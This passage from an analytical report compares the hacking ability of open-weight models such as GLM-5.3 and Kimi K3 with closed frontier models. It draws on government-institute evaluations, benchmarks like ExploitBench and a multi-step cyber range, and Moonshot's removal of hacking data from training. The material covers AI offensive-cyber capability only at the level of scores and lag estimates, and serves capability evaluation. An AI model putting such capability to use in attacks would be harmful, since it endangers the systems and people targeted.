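AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Those jumps hardly affect the lags of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, because both models match closed models from before April. If open-weight developers take a year to reach the level of Mythos Preview, the lag will grow to a year, but nobody can measure that until one of them does. Closed models have kept improving, and in December AISI described a rapid advance in hacking since April.

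In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. That lag is near the top of AISI's July range, though the two organisations use different tests.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of only four months in general ability between January and May 2026. Its figures therefore suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, whereas CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's two figures cover different models and dates, which could explain some of the disagreement. The mix of public and private tests could explain more of it, since open-weight models tend to look better on public tests.

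Government institutes have also tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

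SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark based on real security flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Depending on the test, GLM-5.3 could be anywhere from ahead of Western models in hacking to many months behind them.

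### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Its results seem to reverse GLM-5.2's pattern, with coding close to the frontier and hacking well behind, but the institutes measured only its hacking ability.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release and updated it on 12 August. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 did not reach the top level, full control of the target, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20.

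On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better measure.

These large gaps measure K3's distance from the best models of July 2026, not its lag in months. In AISI's earlier tests with the same token budget, Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview, from April, averaged 22. K3 falls between them, so it lags by roughly three to five months on the range, compared with almost seven months for GLM-5.2.

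K3 did not take full control of any target on ExploitBench, which is not unusual. In the designers' own tests, even GPT-5.5 came close to doing so on only one flaw.

The evidence on software comes mainly from public benchmarks and from K3's developer, Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says the model was designed partly for long coding tasks, and the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3 scored 55.95% on an internal test of such tasks. A score on a company's private test is hard to convert into a lag.

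If K3 was level with the best American models at programming, it was several months further behind in hacking than in software. But developers' figures had also made V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 look much closer to the frontier than CAISI's tests did. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro's overall lag was about six months longer than DeepSeek's benchmarks implied. A similar correction for K3 could make its software lag as long as its hacking lag, or longer. A PortBench score for K3 would help show which lag is longer.

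### Possible explanations for Kimi K3's scores

Limited testing is one possible explanation. The institutes called their assessment preliminary and ran only selected tests because of K3's hosting setup, so K3 might do better on a wider range of tasks. AISI had planned to run its narrow tasks on K3 after its weights were released, but the August update still covers only ExploitBench and The Last Ones.

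*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, suggests that K3 is better at short hacking tasks than the joint assessment implies. K3 did well on self-contained tasks, including attacks on ciphers and browsers. It was also the first open-weight model to solve a scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks. Closed models first did so in early 2026, about half a year before K3. K3 solved none of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, which use real targets.

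Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to security knowledge than to reliability over long tasks. That would explain why K3 often stalled on The Last Ones, though AISI's caution about stalled runs applies here too. It explains the ExploitBench result less well, because each of those tasks concerns a single known flaw and doesn't require a model to move through a network.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a different explanation, distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Anthropic's filters block requests for help with advanced hacking, so Claude's outputs would contain plenty of programming but little advanced hacking. A model trained on them could become good at programming while remaining mediocre at hacking.

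This explanation is conjecture based on an allegation. The Decoder argues that the joint assessment supports it, because the institutes switched off the American models' filters, revealing skills that Moonshot could not have copied. But K3 would also have trailed those models if it were weak at hacking for any other reason. The Decoder also reports that K3 was far behind in mathematics, which filters against hacking would not explain.

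A simpler version of the idea is that K3's training data, whatever its source, contained too little hacking material. No direct evidence supports this for K3, but a later Moonshot experiment shows how much such data can matter.

In October 2026, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the training material and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these restrictions.

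The unrestricted version had more than twice the odds of success, a difference of 0.80 in log-odds. Moonshot's account implies that the two versions were equally good at programming. If so, hacking data made a substantial difference that a coding score would not have reflected.

K3.1 Pro beat K3 at hacking even though Moonshot had tried to keep hacking out of the extra training. The improvement probably came from better general skills, including coding. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's long coding tasks, up from K3's 55.95%. Moonshot may have missed some hacking data, but that is unlikely to explain the whole improvement in hacking.

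K3.1 Pro started from K3, so removing data from later training would not erase what K3 had already learned about hacking. A model that had never seen any hacking data might score much lower than 81%, even if it programmed equally well.
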